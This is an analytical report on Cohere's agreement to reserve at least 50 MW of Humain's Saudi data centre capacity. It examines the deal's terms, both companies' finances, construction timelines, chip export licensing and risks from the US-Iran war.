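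Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, released in mid-2025, the largest training runs at the start of 2028 would take more than 10²⁸ operations. Cohere's best case of 8 × 10²⁶ is less than a tenth of that. The projection may well be too high, since Grok 4 is still the largest run that Epoch AI lists.

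Scale alone does not determine how good a model is. Transformer notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model. A developer with good methods and a narrow aim, such as searching a bank's contracts, can do useful work with far less computing than the largest training runs use. But Cohere's larger rivals also have good methods, and they have 20 times as many chips. Gad's account of the release uses the phrase "next-generation foundation models", which is the safer description because it doesn't imply how the models rank against others.

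The claim that this is one of the region's largest dedicated deployments is easier to defend, at least for the summer of 2026. Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 MW early in the year, so 50 MW for one customer would have equalled more than a tenth of the national total. Humain's own Nvidia cloud provided only 1.1 MW when it launched in September, according to Ismail (2026).

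Other announced projects in the Gulf are much bigger. Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. The 2028 figure is 15 times Cohere's share, even if Cohere's share uses Vera Rubin chips. Within Saudi Arabia, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain is seeking a builder for a 100 MW site with an option to double it. Fortune (2025) also reports a plan to install 500 MW of AMD's chips within five years. Many of these projects, like Cohere's, may open late or smaller than planned. If they all open on schedule, Cohere's 50 MW will be a mid-sized deployment by Gulf standards in its first months of operation.

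## What does each company gain?

Cohere stands to gain machines for training, and Humain stands to gain rent and a foreign customer it can cite to lenders. Fifty megawatts is less than 3% of the 1.9 gigawatts that Humain wants to have by 2030, but the agreement would probably be several times larger than either of the other two supply contracts Cohere has signed since June.

### Cohere's computing supply

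Cohere rents its computing from other companies. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised up to C$240 million in funding towards a C$725 million project to give Cohere computing capacity in the country. The supplier is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, according to The Logic's *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*. The government expected the project's new data centre to open in 2025. It said the project was for developing and scaling AI in Canada, which could cover both training and inference.

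In June 2026 Cohere secured computing at the 14 MW site in Merritt, British Columbia. The telecoms company Bell owns the building, and Buzz HPC, a unit of HIVE, supplies the GPUs. Particle.news' *HIVE Wins $220M Bell‑Cohere Sovereign AI GPU Contract* describes a three-year agreement, worth about $220 million, for 2,304 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs that should start running between late 2026 and early 2027. They will host Cohere's AI models for businesses in Canada, so Merritt is mainly for inference.

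The 14 MW probably overstates what Cohere gets at Merritt. At the 2.3 kW that Humain allows for each Blackwell Ultra GPU, 2,304 GPUs would need a little over 5 MW. The Saudi capacity would be about seven times Merritt's when measured in GPUs, compared with three and a half times in megawatts.

The Humain announcement came three weeks after Merritt, and Cohere will most likely use Humain's capacity for training and research. The purpose of the October contract with Boost Run is less clear, since Compute Forecast describes only dedicated GPUs and related services. Boost Run works from data centres in several American cities, and Cohere should begin accepting its machines in the second quarter of 2027.

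Cohere may also get computing in Germany. Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl, plans to supply Cohere through its cloud business, StackIT, after Cohere merges with Aleph Alpha. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that Schwarz is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. Cohere would presumably get only part of that capacity.

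### Why a developer reserves capacity so early

Cohere and Humain announced their deal about 15 months before the start of the target quarter. The lead times for Merritt and Boost Run were roughly half as long. The most likely reason for the difference is that Humain has more left to build.

A large training run needs thousands of GPUs in one place, joined by a fast network. A developer can rent a few dozen at short notice, but a block of 16,000 is rarely available because leaving it idle would cost its owner about $1 million a day at the rates SemiAnalysis gives. Suppliers therefore tend to look for a customer before installing the machines. The customer's plans also affect the design, since racks for training need more powerful cooling and a faster network than many older data halls can provide.

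Cohere also has to plan its research around the number of chips it will have. That number limits the size of the model it can train in 2028, so its researchers need to know it before they choose a design and start the smaller experiments that precede the main training run. If a developer waits to secure capacity until its model is ready to train, competitors may have already taken it.

Reserving early is risky because prices may fall, the developer may need less than it expected, or the supplier may deliver late. Cohere's contract with Boost Run protects it against late delivery. If Boost Run has not delivered a minimum amount of equipment by 15 July 2027, Cohere can end the contract and recover everything it has paid in advance. Cohere has therefore negotiated such a clause before, so its lawyers very likely raised one with Humain.

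### Selling in the Gulf

Hemmadi says Cohere is trying to expand in the Gulf, where the Saudi telecoms company STC is already a client. Humain could help Cohere reach ministries and state-owned companies that a Toronto firm would find hard to approach alone. Cohere has worked this way before. The research firm Sacra now lists two of its earlier development partners, Fujitsu and LG, among its large customers with multi-year contracts.

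However, Cohere does not need 50 MW in Saudi Arabia to sell software there. Sacra estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, and a Saudi customer with a private deployment would not have to rent anything from Humain. The Saudi machines would matter more to customers who want their data to stay in the kingdom but don't want to run the equipment.

Gulf sales alone are also unlikely to pay for the capacity. At SemiAnalysis's rates, 16,000 GPUs would cost between $320 million and $700 million a year. At the Merritt contract's implied price of about $3.60 per GPU-hour, they would cost roughly $500 million, though Humain may charge less and the Merritt price may leave out some of what Bell provides. Cohere has 300 customers, who probably pay an average of no more than about $2 million a year each. It would need about 250 more of them to cover $500 million. A few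 large government contracts could change that calculation, but the case for the Saudi capacity depends mostly on the models Cohere can train with it.

### Cohere's finances in late 2026

The estimate of $2 million per customer is based on Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the contracts in force at a given moment. Sacra estimates that this reached $240 million in 2025, up from $62 million at the end of 2024. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, gives the same $240 million as Cohere's revenue for the year. The $240 million is more likely annual recurring revenue, in which case Cohere's sales for all of 2025 were lower.

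Cohere's recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, according to company figures reported in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026). Cohere did not give the amount. If recurring revenue in September 2025 was no higher than the $240 million Cohere reached in 2025, it was at most about $640 million a year later. Even at that level, $500 million a year would be a very large bill for Cohere.

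Cohere has found two sources of new capital since July. One is Schwarz Group, already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, which plans to provide €500 million (about $573 million) as part of Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that the two companies announced their plan in April 2026 and signed the agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

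Aleph Alpha brings little income, with less than €1 million of revenue in 2023, and it has moved from building frontier models to making software that fits AI into customers' systems. Cohere is more likely attracted by Aleph Alpha's position with German government agencies and by Schwarz's money and computing. The latest report on the acquisition, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 29 October 2026), described Cohere as "in the final steps", so the merger is best treated as signed but not complete.

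The larger source is the Series E, Cohere's latest sale of new shares to private investors. On 29 October Cohere (2026) announced that a first group of investors had committed, known as an initial close, and that it aimed to raise up to C$7 billion. Schwarz leads the round, and the new investors include Bell's venture arm and the Canadian government. Cohere declined to say how much it had secured, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the initial close included "most of it".

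Press reports give two valuations for Cohere, C$35.7 billion and $20.5 billion, which differ even after conversion because Bloomberg's $20.5 billion excludes the new money. Adding a full round of $5 billion gives $25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at the exchange rate of 1.4 implied by the reported sums. Cohere's higher figure therefore seems to include the full C$7 billion, for which it would give up about a fifth of the company.

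Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion), which would buy about 4.5% of Cohere at that valuation. In return, Cohere has promised to put at least C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) into additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere will also create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and keep its headquarters and incorporation there. The government will pay in stages and check progress against these commitments. According to Riehl's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026), venture capitalists were still asking which milestones Cohere must meet and how much control the government gets.

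### Does Cohere still need the Saudi capacity?

The new money makes the Saudi capacity more affordable. Five years at $500 million a year would cost $2.5 billion, half of what a full Series E would raise. In July, before the round, Cohere would have found it hard to guarantee payments on that scale. Perhaps Humain offered a price well below the market, Cohere was already counting on new capital, or Cohere did not promise to pay for all 50 MW. The published terms fit any of these explanations.

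It is harder to judge whether Cohere now needs the Saudi capacity less. The Canadian commitment averages about $300 million a year from 2027 to 2030. At the rates above, that would rent between 7,000 and 15,000 GPUs, so Cohere could end up with nearly as much new computing in Canada as in Saudi Arabia. The condition, as published, sets a minimum for spending in Canada and no limit on spending elsewhere, but Cohere has to fund both. With Merritt and Boost Run included, its computing bill could approach $1 billion a year. A full Series E would cover about five years of that if none of it went to salaries.

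Cohere may well want all of it. The Canadian government expects the investment to let the company build "far more advanced models", which would take more computing to train. If Humain does not split the 50 MW between sites, Cohere would also get a large number of GPUs in one place, which several smaller contracts can't easily provide. Boost Run's machines, for example, may be in several cities.

On balance, the money reduces Cohere's dependence on Humain more than it reduces its need for computing. If the Saudi machines are late, Cohere can now afford to rent elsewhere, and it will soon have a large shareholder with its own data centre. Cohere would also be in a stronger position to negotiate any terms the two companies left open in July.

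### Why Humain needs customers it can name

A company that borrows to build a data centre has to convince the lender that someone will pay to use it. Suppose two builders each want a loan for 50 MW of GPUs. One has a five-year take-or-pay contract with a solvent tenant, so the lender can compare that income with the repayments. The other has only a forecast, so the lender must guess how much of the site will be rented and what a GPU-hour will sell for in 2029. The lender will offer the second builder a smaller loan, charge more interest, or ask the owner to guarantee the debt.

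Humain's owners are arms of the Saudi state, which could give such a guarantee. But PIF wants its companies to take less of its money, and Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that it had been explicit about this. He described Humain's planned share listing as a way to raise permanent capital and lower the cost of its debt, because a listed company publishes audited accounts that lenders can study. He also saw a problem with the timing, because if Humain lists in 2029, most of its construction spending will still be ahead and it would have to show investors signed customers instead of a record of profits. In the meantime, Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a fund to build data centres.

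Cohere's value to a lender depends on terms that the companies have not published. A binding contract at market prices would bring Humain roughly $500 million a year, while a stated intention to reserve capacity would bring publicity, which may help attract other customers but would not provide money to repay a loan. Humain has also gained from Cohere's Series E, because a tenant with perhaps $5 billion of new capital and the Canadian government among its shareholders is a much better credit risk than Cohere was in July.

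### Humain's other partners

Humain has made at least four other comparable deals with AI companies. Its deal with xAI differs most from the Cohere agreement because it includes an investment by Humain. That stake is the firm part of the deal and gives Humain a share in xAI's success, but it does not oblige xAI to rent anything.

The other three deals came after Cohere's. The terms in the table are from Mistral AI, The Datatech Times and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). "Firm" here means only that the companies announced it as something they will do.

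| Partner | Firm | Exploratory or preliminary |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere (July) | Humain will set aside at least 50 MW; the two will develop models together | Growth beyond 50 MW over five years |
| Mistral AI (August) | Joint work on models, starting with cybersecurity and voice | Use of Humain's data centres; a joint sales strategy |
| Reflection AI (September) | Humain will host its models in Saudi Arabia | Buying compute; customising the models |
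| Nebius (October) | Signature of a preliminary agreement | Taking up to 50 MW, in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027 |

Cohere and Humain named a quantity of computing but no sum of money. Mistral and Humain, by contrast, put a rough value on their collaboration, "hundreds of millions of Euros", without stating who pays whom, and Mistral said only that it "will explore" using Humain's data centres. Mistral's notice to investors also mentions "subsequent commercial agreements", which suggests that Mistral and Humain had not yet settled all the terms.

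Reflection AI publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Humain can offer them to Saudi customers whether or not Reflection rents GPUs from it. This makes the hosting arrangement easy to carry out but less valuable to Humain as a source of rent.

The Nebius agreement is the closest match to Cohere's in size and date. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands that rents out computing, would take up to 50 MW of a planned 360 MW campus at Oxagon, the industrial part of Neom, Saudi Arabia's new development on the Red Sea. It could take only 10 MW and stay within the announced terms, whereas Cohere's 50 MW is a minimum.

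Arab News calls Nebius the first customer for the Oxagon campus. Cohere had announced its agreement three months earlier, so either Humain plans to put Cohere's machines elsewhere or it had not yet assigned them a site in October. The article also describes the Nebius agreement as Humain's first commercial milestone, which is odd if Humain already had a binding contract with Cohere for at least as much capacity. The wording may just be loose, since Humain had announced other customers before Cohere and Nebius.

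Cohere's agreement is the firmest of the four on computing, because Humain has named a minimum quantity for Cohere but not for Mistral, Reflection or Nebius. The unnamed American customer in The National's report on the Nvidia expansion may have a firmer commitment, because Humain has matched that customer's 50 MW with a chip supplier, but Humain can get little publicity from an unnamed customer.

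### Is any equity tied to the deal?

Humain plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which Amin has said could launch by the end of 2026. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said, and according to Hancock he will limit the fund to companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing staff in the kingdom.

Cohere would seem to meet the condition once it uses the 50 MW. But neither company has disclosed an investment by Humain in Cohere, an option to make one, or a promise of shares in exchange for computing. Dina's list of Series E investors does not include Humain, and no public evidence connects Humain's planned fund to Cohere.

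The question is still reasonable because several of Cohere's other suppliers are also its investors. Bell owns the Merritt building, buys Cohere's software and has joined the Series E. Schwarz leads the round and plans to supply computing. Nvidia holds shares in Cohere, makes the GPUs at Merritt and also sells GPUs to Humain. Such arrangements can help a young company get computing it could not otherwise afford, but they also make its demand harder for outsiders to judge. If a supplier invests $100 million in a customer and the customer spends the same $100 million on the supplier's machines, the supplier reports revenue even though no new money has come in. A lender to Humain would want to know whether Cohere's rent came from sales and independent investors or from Humain itself.

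Humain and Cohere have one shareholder in common, Aramco. Aramco now owns 49% of Humain, and its venture capital arm includes Prosperity7 Ventures, which Dina names among the Series E backers that had already invested in Cohere. Through Aramco, the Saudi state also has an indirect holding in Cohere.

Prosperity7's holding in Cohere is not public, but it is probably small given Cohere's valuation. In July, Aramco had not yet completed its purchase of the Humain shares. Someone at Aramco may have introduced Humain and Cohere, but there is no evidence of this, and both companies had obvious commercial reasons to talk without an introduction.

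Aramco's stakes in both companies also don't suggest that Cohere got a low price. If Prosperity7, Aramco's venture fund, owned 1% of Cohere, then for every extra $100 that Cohere paid Humain in rent, Aramco's share of Humain's income would rise by $49 and its share of Cohere's would fall by $1, so Aramco would do better if Cohere paid more. Holding both stakes gives Aramco a reason to want the deal to go ahead, and perhaps a better view of both companies' plans than other investors have. It does not show that Aramco influenced the terms, or that Cohere gave up shares to get the capacity.

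## Can the capacity be running by the end of 2027?

Humain could plausibly have some machines running for Cohere by December 2027, but the full 50 MW is more likely to be ready in 2028. Less than 13 months remain, and the one Humain builder with a public schedule allows 16 months for a data centre of about that size. Cohere's machines therefore need a building already under construction, and Humain plans to house other customers in 2027 too. Humain also has to get the chips and US permission to import them.

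### What Humain operates now

Humain had 1.1 MW in operation when it launched its Nvidia cloud in September 2026. That is enough for about 480 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at the 2.3 kW Humain allows for each. According to Ismail, customers were using more than 90% of the cluster. A few customers can fill a cluster that small, so this does not confirm that demand exceeds supply, although Middle East AI News took it that way. Humain plans to have about 35 MW by mid-2027, which matches the present 1.1 MW plus the 34 MW of the October Nvidia expansion that is not for the American customer.

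Humain has also received Qualcomm racks for inference. The first phase has 1,024 accelerators, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. It probably draws less than a megawatt. Humain's target for that data centre was 200 MW in 2026.

Earlier schedules for Saudi sites have slipped or shrunk. In 2025 Humain was building sites in Riyadh and Dammam and expected to open both in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW each, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. "Up to" allowed for a smaller opening, but the cloud Humain launched in September had about 1% of the capacity planned for one site.

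In February 2025, the developer DataVolt agreed with Neom to have 1.5 GW operational at Oxagon by 2028. DataVolt and Humain now expect the first 100 MW in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain was not a party to the original plan, so only the Riyadh and Dammam dates count against its forecasting.

### Which buildings could host Cohere

Humain has not named a site for Cohere. The best candidate on timing is a project by Al-Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi-listed technology company that designs and builds data centres for Humain under a series of work orders. The first order covers 50 MW and has contributed to MIS's accounts since the second quarter of 2026, according to Akhbaar24's *إم آي إس" تستلم أمر العمل الأول من "هيوماين" بقدرة 50 ميغاواط*.

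Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reports that in August Humain raised the project from 50 MW to 250 MW, to be built in phases. MIS received its third and fourth orders on 10 October and has 16 months to complete each, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. It would therefore finish them around February 2028. Each order is worth at least 1.71 billion riyals ($457 million), close to a fifth of the contract for all 250 MW, so each probably covers about 50 MW.

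If the first order also takes 16 months and work began between April and June 2026, MIS would finish between August and October 2027. Humain would then have two to four months to install and test the computers before the end of the year. This is tight but possible, especially if MIS hands over the data halls one at a time.

| Site | Capacity | Stage | Prospects for Cohere in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
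| MIS, first order | 50 MW | Work since about the second quarter of 2026 | Good, if Humain has not given it to another customer |
| MIS, third and fourth orders | Probably about 50 MW each | Ordered in October 2026 | Around two months too late on the stated schedule |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction since the end of August 2026 | A first block at best |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Seeking a builder since October 2026 | Poor |
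| 6 GW campus | 6 GW | Contractor helping with early planning | None |

The dates given for Oxagon differ. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) gives 2028 for the first 100 MW. ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026), citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, reports that capacity for Nebius will come online in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both dates can be right if DataVolt opens a first hall in late 2027 and finishes the 100 MW the following year. At MIS's pace of 16 months, DataVolt would have to start a building by 31 August 2026 to complete it by the end of 2027.

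Nebius would take up to half of the 100 MW at Oxagon, which leaves enough for Cohere's 50 MW minimum. But the preliminary agreement makes Nebius an anchor customer, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. DataVolt would therefore probably give Nebius the first hall, and Cohere would have to wait for a later one.

Al-Saad would not be ready by the end of 2027. If Humain awarded the building contract, which MEED values at about $1 billion, in January 2027 and the work took 16 months, construction would finish in May 2028. The computers would still have to be installed after that.

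The 6 GW campus is further off. According to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), Humain has appointed the contractor for the campus's roads, utilities and similar works through early contractor involvement, in which the builder advises before the design is finished.

Humain also has smaller options. An Egyptian and Indian joint venture won a contract to build a data centre in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). The contract appears to be for Humain and worth about $200 million. At the $10 million per megawatt implied by the Al-Saad estimate, that would pay for perhaps 20 MW. Al-Eqtisadiah's *المعمر" توسع مشاريعها مع "هيوماين" بترسية تشكل 30% من إيراداتها* (2026) reports that MIS won a contract in June worth at least 382 million riyals ($102 million) to host Humain's equipment. Humain could start Cohere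 in rented space like this and move it later, but splitting the GPUs between buildings would make them less useful for one large training run.

### Other customers need the same space

The MIS building looks less promising once the other customers are included. Humain plans to install 84 MW of Nvidia equipment there between late 2026 and August 2027. Cohere's 50 MW and up to 50 MW for Nebius would follow from the fourth quarter, for a total of up to 184 MW in little more than a year. According to Hancock, data centre capacity in all of Saudi Arabia grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, which is less than 100 MW a year.

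The American customer's 50 MW is due in June 2027, a little before MIS would finish its first building on a 16-month schedule. Humain may be putting that customer elsewhere, perhaps at one of the sites it started in 2025, and keeping the MIS building for Cohere. Or MIS may be ahead of that schedule and the building may go to the American customer, in which case Cohere would have to wait for the next one.

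Another possible tenant is Together AI, an American cloud company. On 31 August the site that published Ismail's article reported that Humain and Together AI would build a 250 MW data centre. MIS's project had grown to 250 MW five days earlier. The matching sizes may be a coincidence, but if the two are the same project, Humain has less room there for Cohere.

### Power

Saudi Arabia has plenty of fuel, but each site needs its own high-voltage connection, with a substation and transformers to lower the voltage. On 8 November 2026, Humain signed two loans with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state lender. The larger, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of IT capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article on an investment company's blog.

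This loan probably comes too late to help Cohere in 2027. Large transformers often take more than a year to arrive, and the contractor still has to install and test them. The grid connection for whichever building opens for Cohere next year must have been arranged well before November, as MIS presumably did for the 50 MW it was already working on. A grid operator can also provide a 50 MW connection much more easily than a one-gigawatt connection. Lack of a connection could easily delay Humain's growth after 2027, but for Cohere it is a smaller risk than a late building.

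### The targets for 2030

Humain's target for 2030 rose from 1.9 GW in September to 3 GW in November, and it wants more than 6 GW by 2034. Cooling and other overhead probably don't explain the whole difference between the two 2030 figures. Infra asks the data centres it finances to aim for a total power draw of no more than 1.4 times their IT power. At that ratio, 1.9 GW of IT power needs about 2.7 GW in total, 0.3 GW less than the November target.

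Humain may have raised its target when Aramco bought its stake, or it may now be counting data centres that Aramco is contributing. The 3 GW could also refer to finished buildings and the 1.9 GW to installed computers, since operators often finish a hall before they have chips for it.

Even the lower target would require Humain to add about 475 MW a year from now until the end of 2030, roughly five times the whole country's recent pace. Humain could fall far short of that target and still deliver Cohere's 50 MW. The target adds some risk for Cohere, though, because Humain's many projects will compete for the same contractors, engineers and cash.

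### Money

Cohere's 50 MW would cost Humain about $1.5 billion if Humain pays for both the building and the computers. For the building, MIS's first order is worth at least 1.88 billion riyals, or about $500 million, for 50 MW. For the computers, Fortune valued Humain's agreement with AMD at $10 billion for 500 MW, or $1 billion for 50 MW. The AMD figure is only a rough guide, because Cohere may get different chips and the figure may cover more than equipment.

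Humain can afford this. Aramco is putting $2.6 billion into the company during 2026, and the two Infra loans total $667 million. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the loans as the first under a lending programme for AI data centres. A non-binding framework in January had offered up to $1.2 billion to support 250 MW, and Humain has now signed loans for a little over half of that. Nobody has disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much Humain has drawn.

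The smaller loan, of up to $293 million, is for GPUs using about 25 MW of IT power. At the AMD price, it would cover a little over half the cost of that equipment. These GPUs are probably not Cohere's, because 25 MW closely matches Humain's plan for its own cloud. Humain plans to add 34 MW there, which would include about 24 MW of IT power at the ratio of 1.4.

Cohere could help Humain meet Infra's lending rules. According to Nexithon Technologies, when Infra commits money to a project, customers must have contracted for at least half of the capacity or be in advanced negotiations for it. Cohere could therefore count towards that half even if it and Humain have not signed a final contract. A 100 MW building with 50 MW for Cohere and no customer for the rest would meet the requirement.

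The wider programme is much harder to pay for. MIS's full contract is worth at least $2.3 billion and Al-Saad's about $1 billion, so these two projects would use all the money from Aramco and Infra before Humain bought any chips for them. PIF wants to put in less, so Humain will need outside money such as its planned $2.5 billion fund. A share listing in 2029 would come too late to pay for anything that opens in 2027.

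A shortage of money alone is therefore unlikely to stop the Cohere project. If Humain runs short, it will have to decide which projects to finish first, and a customer with a binding contract and penalties for late delivery would have a strong claim to priority. The published terms do not show whether Cohere has either.

### Chips

Humain's October expansion with Nvidia does not seem to include anything for Cohere. Of the 70 MW of Vera Rubin equipment, 50 MW is for the American customer and 20 MW is for Humain's cloud, which probably also gets the 14 MW of Blackwell Ultra. Installation of the Blackwell Ultra machines should begin before the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The Vera Rubin machines are due between June and August 2027, but both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements.

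Cohere's GPUs would need a separate order or a later addition to this one. Humain has time to place it. If the building is ready in October 2027, Humain needs the racks around then, ten months from now. Nvidia should have been selling Vera Rubin for some time by then, but if it cannot meet all its orders, it may supply much larger customers before a 50 MW one.

Humain has announced far bigger plans with Nvidia, including one in November 2025 to install up to 600,000 GPUs over three years. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* says that part of this total is for the United States. This is a planned total, not an order, and Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts towards it.

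AMD is the main alternative. Its chips can train large models, and a joint venture between Humain, AMD and Cisco aims to install up to 1 GW by 2030. Cohere would have to adapt its training software to AMD's chips and test it on them. This takes engineers' time but is easier to do before the machines arrive. AMD's chips also need US permission, so switching supplier would not solve a licensing problem.

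### How US permission works

The seller applies to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence to export the chips to Saudi Arabia. The application identifies the chips, the buyer, where the chips will run and what they will be used for. The bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. It looks especially closely at whether a Chinese company could obtain the chips or use them over a network.

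In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to Humain of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent, and gave the Emirati company G42 a similar approval. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the bureau monitors whether they comply.

The department did not publish those requirements. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, Mohammed Soliman argued that it should. He also wanted a defined period between approval and delivery, because chips lose much of their value if paperwork delays them for months. He equates a gigawatt with about 500,000 chips, and at that ratio 35,000 chips would use 70 MW.

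Humain was slow to use the approval, at least in its own cloud. In September 2026 that cloud had 1.1 MW, enough to power about 480 GPUs, or less than 2% of the 35,000 approved. Humain may have others installed elsewhere or in storage. But ten months after the approval, buildings and deliveries appear to have held it back more than the size of the licence, though the licence could become the bigger constraint in 2027.

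The United Arab Emirates now has much easier access to American AI chips. On 10 July 2026, the day after Humain and Cohere announced their agreement, the US removed the licence requirement for the Emirati government and for approved companies (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of American companies such as Amazon and xAI. G42's exemption lasts until 2027 unless the company changes its structure, according to Hancock.

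Soliman told Hancock that outside investors would help Humain prepare for a similar arrangement. Since then, Humain has sold 49% of itself to Aramco, which the Saudi state also controls. Fortune reported in 2025 that Aramco had spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Running a Chinese model does not give a Chinese company access to American chips, but a licensing officer would probably ask about it.

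On 16 November 2026, the US tightened its rules on AI chip sales to countries other than Saudi Arabia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new limits on sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Sellers with business under way in those five countries have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Saudi buyers already needed licences.

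The rule could still affect Humain, because it requires data centres to investigate their customers, including whether people in the embargoed countries own or control them. Cohere should pass easily, since it is Canadian and its shareholders include the Canadian government and Nvidia. A licence application that names Cohere as the user would probably be easier to approve than one for cloud capacity that Humain could rent to anybody.

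The department issued the rule without the usual notice or public comment, so it can also change the conditions for Saudi Arabia quickly. Before Cohere's machines are due, it could give the kingdom the same treatment as the United Arab Emirates, or delay new licences during a political dispute.

### Do 35,000 chips cover Cohere?

The October expansion needs about 27,000 GPUs, and Cohere's 50 MW would take about 15,000 if all of them are Vera Rubin GPUs. The total of about 42,000 is about 7,000 more than the November 2025 approval allows. This comparison counts every GPU as one GB300, but the department's statement refers to the "equivalent" of GB300s without explaining how to calculate it.

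US export rules usually rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. So a faster chip would use up more of the allowance. A Vera Rubin GPU is 1.6 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra GPU with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. The table uses both ratios.

| How one Vera Rubin GPU counts | October expansion | Cohere | Total |
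|---|---|---|---|
| As 1 GB300 | 27,000 | 15,000 | 42,000 |
| As 1.6, by 16-bit speed | 39,600 | 24,000 | 63,600 |
| As 3.5, by 8-bit speed | 79,500 | 52,500 | 132,000 |

All three totals exceed 35,000. If speed matters, the October expansion exceeds 35,000 even without Cohere. Humain's first supercomputer has 18,000 GPUs, which would add to the totals if they are separate from the 84 MW.

Two things could make the allowance go further. First, each Nvidia GB300 superchip contains two GPUs, so if the department meant 35,000 superchips, Humain could import 70,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, enough for the first two totals in the table. Second, the American customer may have its own licence for its 50 MW, or about 15,000 GPUs. Excluding those GPUs reduces the simple count to 27,000, which is within the 35,000 limit, and the count by 16-bit speed to 39,600, which is still over it.

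Humain may also have received further licences. The Commerce Department normally keeps individual licences confidential, so the public might not hear of a new one until the chips arrive. The department promised in 2025 to keep supporting exports to Saudi Arabia, and Nvidia and Humain would have had little reason to announce 70 MW of Vera Rubin equipment in October if they expected a refusal. Humain very likely needs more permission than it received in November 2025 to serve all these customers. It will probably get that permission, but the timing is uncertain.

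### The war with Iran

The war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, more than four months before Humain and Cohere announced their agreement, so both companies knew about it when they chose the fourth quarter of 2027. Humain told Bloomberg in early September that its timetable was still on track, according to Hancock. But it was seeking investors for its $2.5 billion fund that same week, which gave it a strong reason to sound confident.

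The contracts signed since February are better evidence. Humain has enlarged the MIS project fivefold and started work at Oxagon, and MIS, DataVolt and Nebius have all made plans with it. It also borrowed from Infra during the conflict, although Infra is a state lender and may accept risks that a private bank would not.

The war could delay the site by disrupting shipping, even if the site isn't damaged. Ships can reach Dammam, on the Gulf coast, only through the Strait of Hormuz, and in September MEED reported that risk in the strait was changing investment in Gulf ports. Equipment for Riyadh can instead land at Jeddah, on the Red Sea, and continue by road. Oxagon is also on the Red Sea. GPU racks can travel by air, but large transformers and generators usually have to go by sea.

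Insurance could also cause delay. Ordinary property policies generally exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover, which costs more when attacks are frequent. A building with 50 MW of GPUs could hold $1 billion of equipment. A private lender would probably insist on this cover before releasing money, but the Saudi state could carry the risk itself.

Damage to undersea cables would matter less to Cohere if it uses the machines mainly for training. Once the training data is in the building, a run can continue with a poor international connection. A model with 400 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 800 gigabytes, small enough to carry out on one ordinary disk. A broken cable would do much more harm to a service answering users in Europe or Canada.

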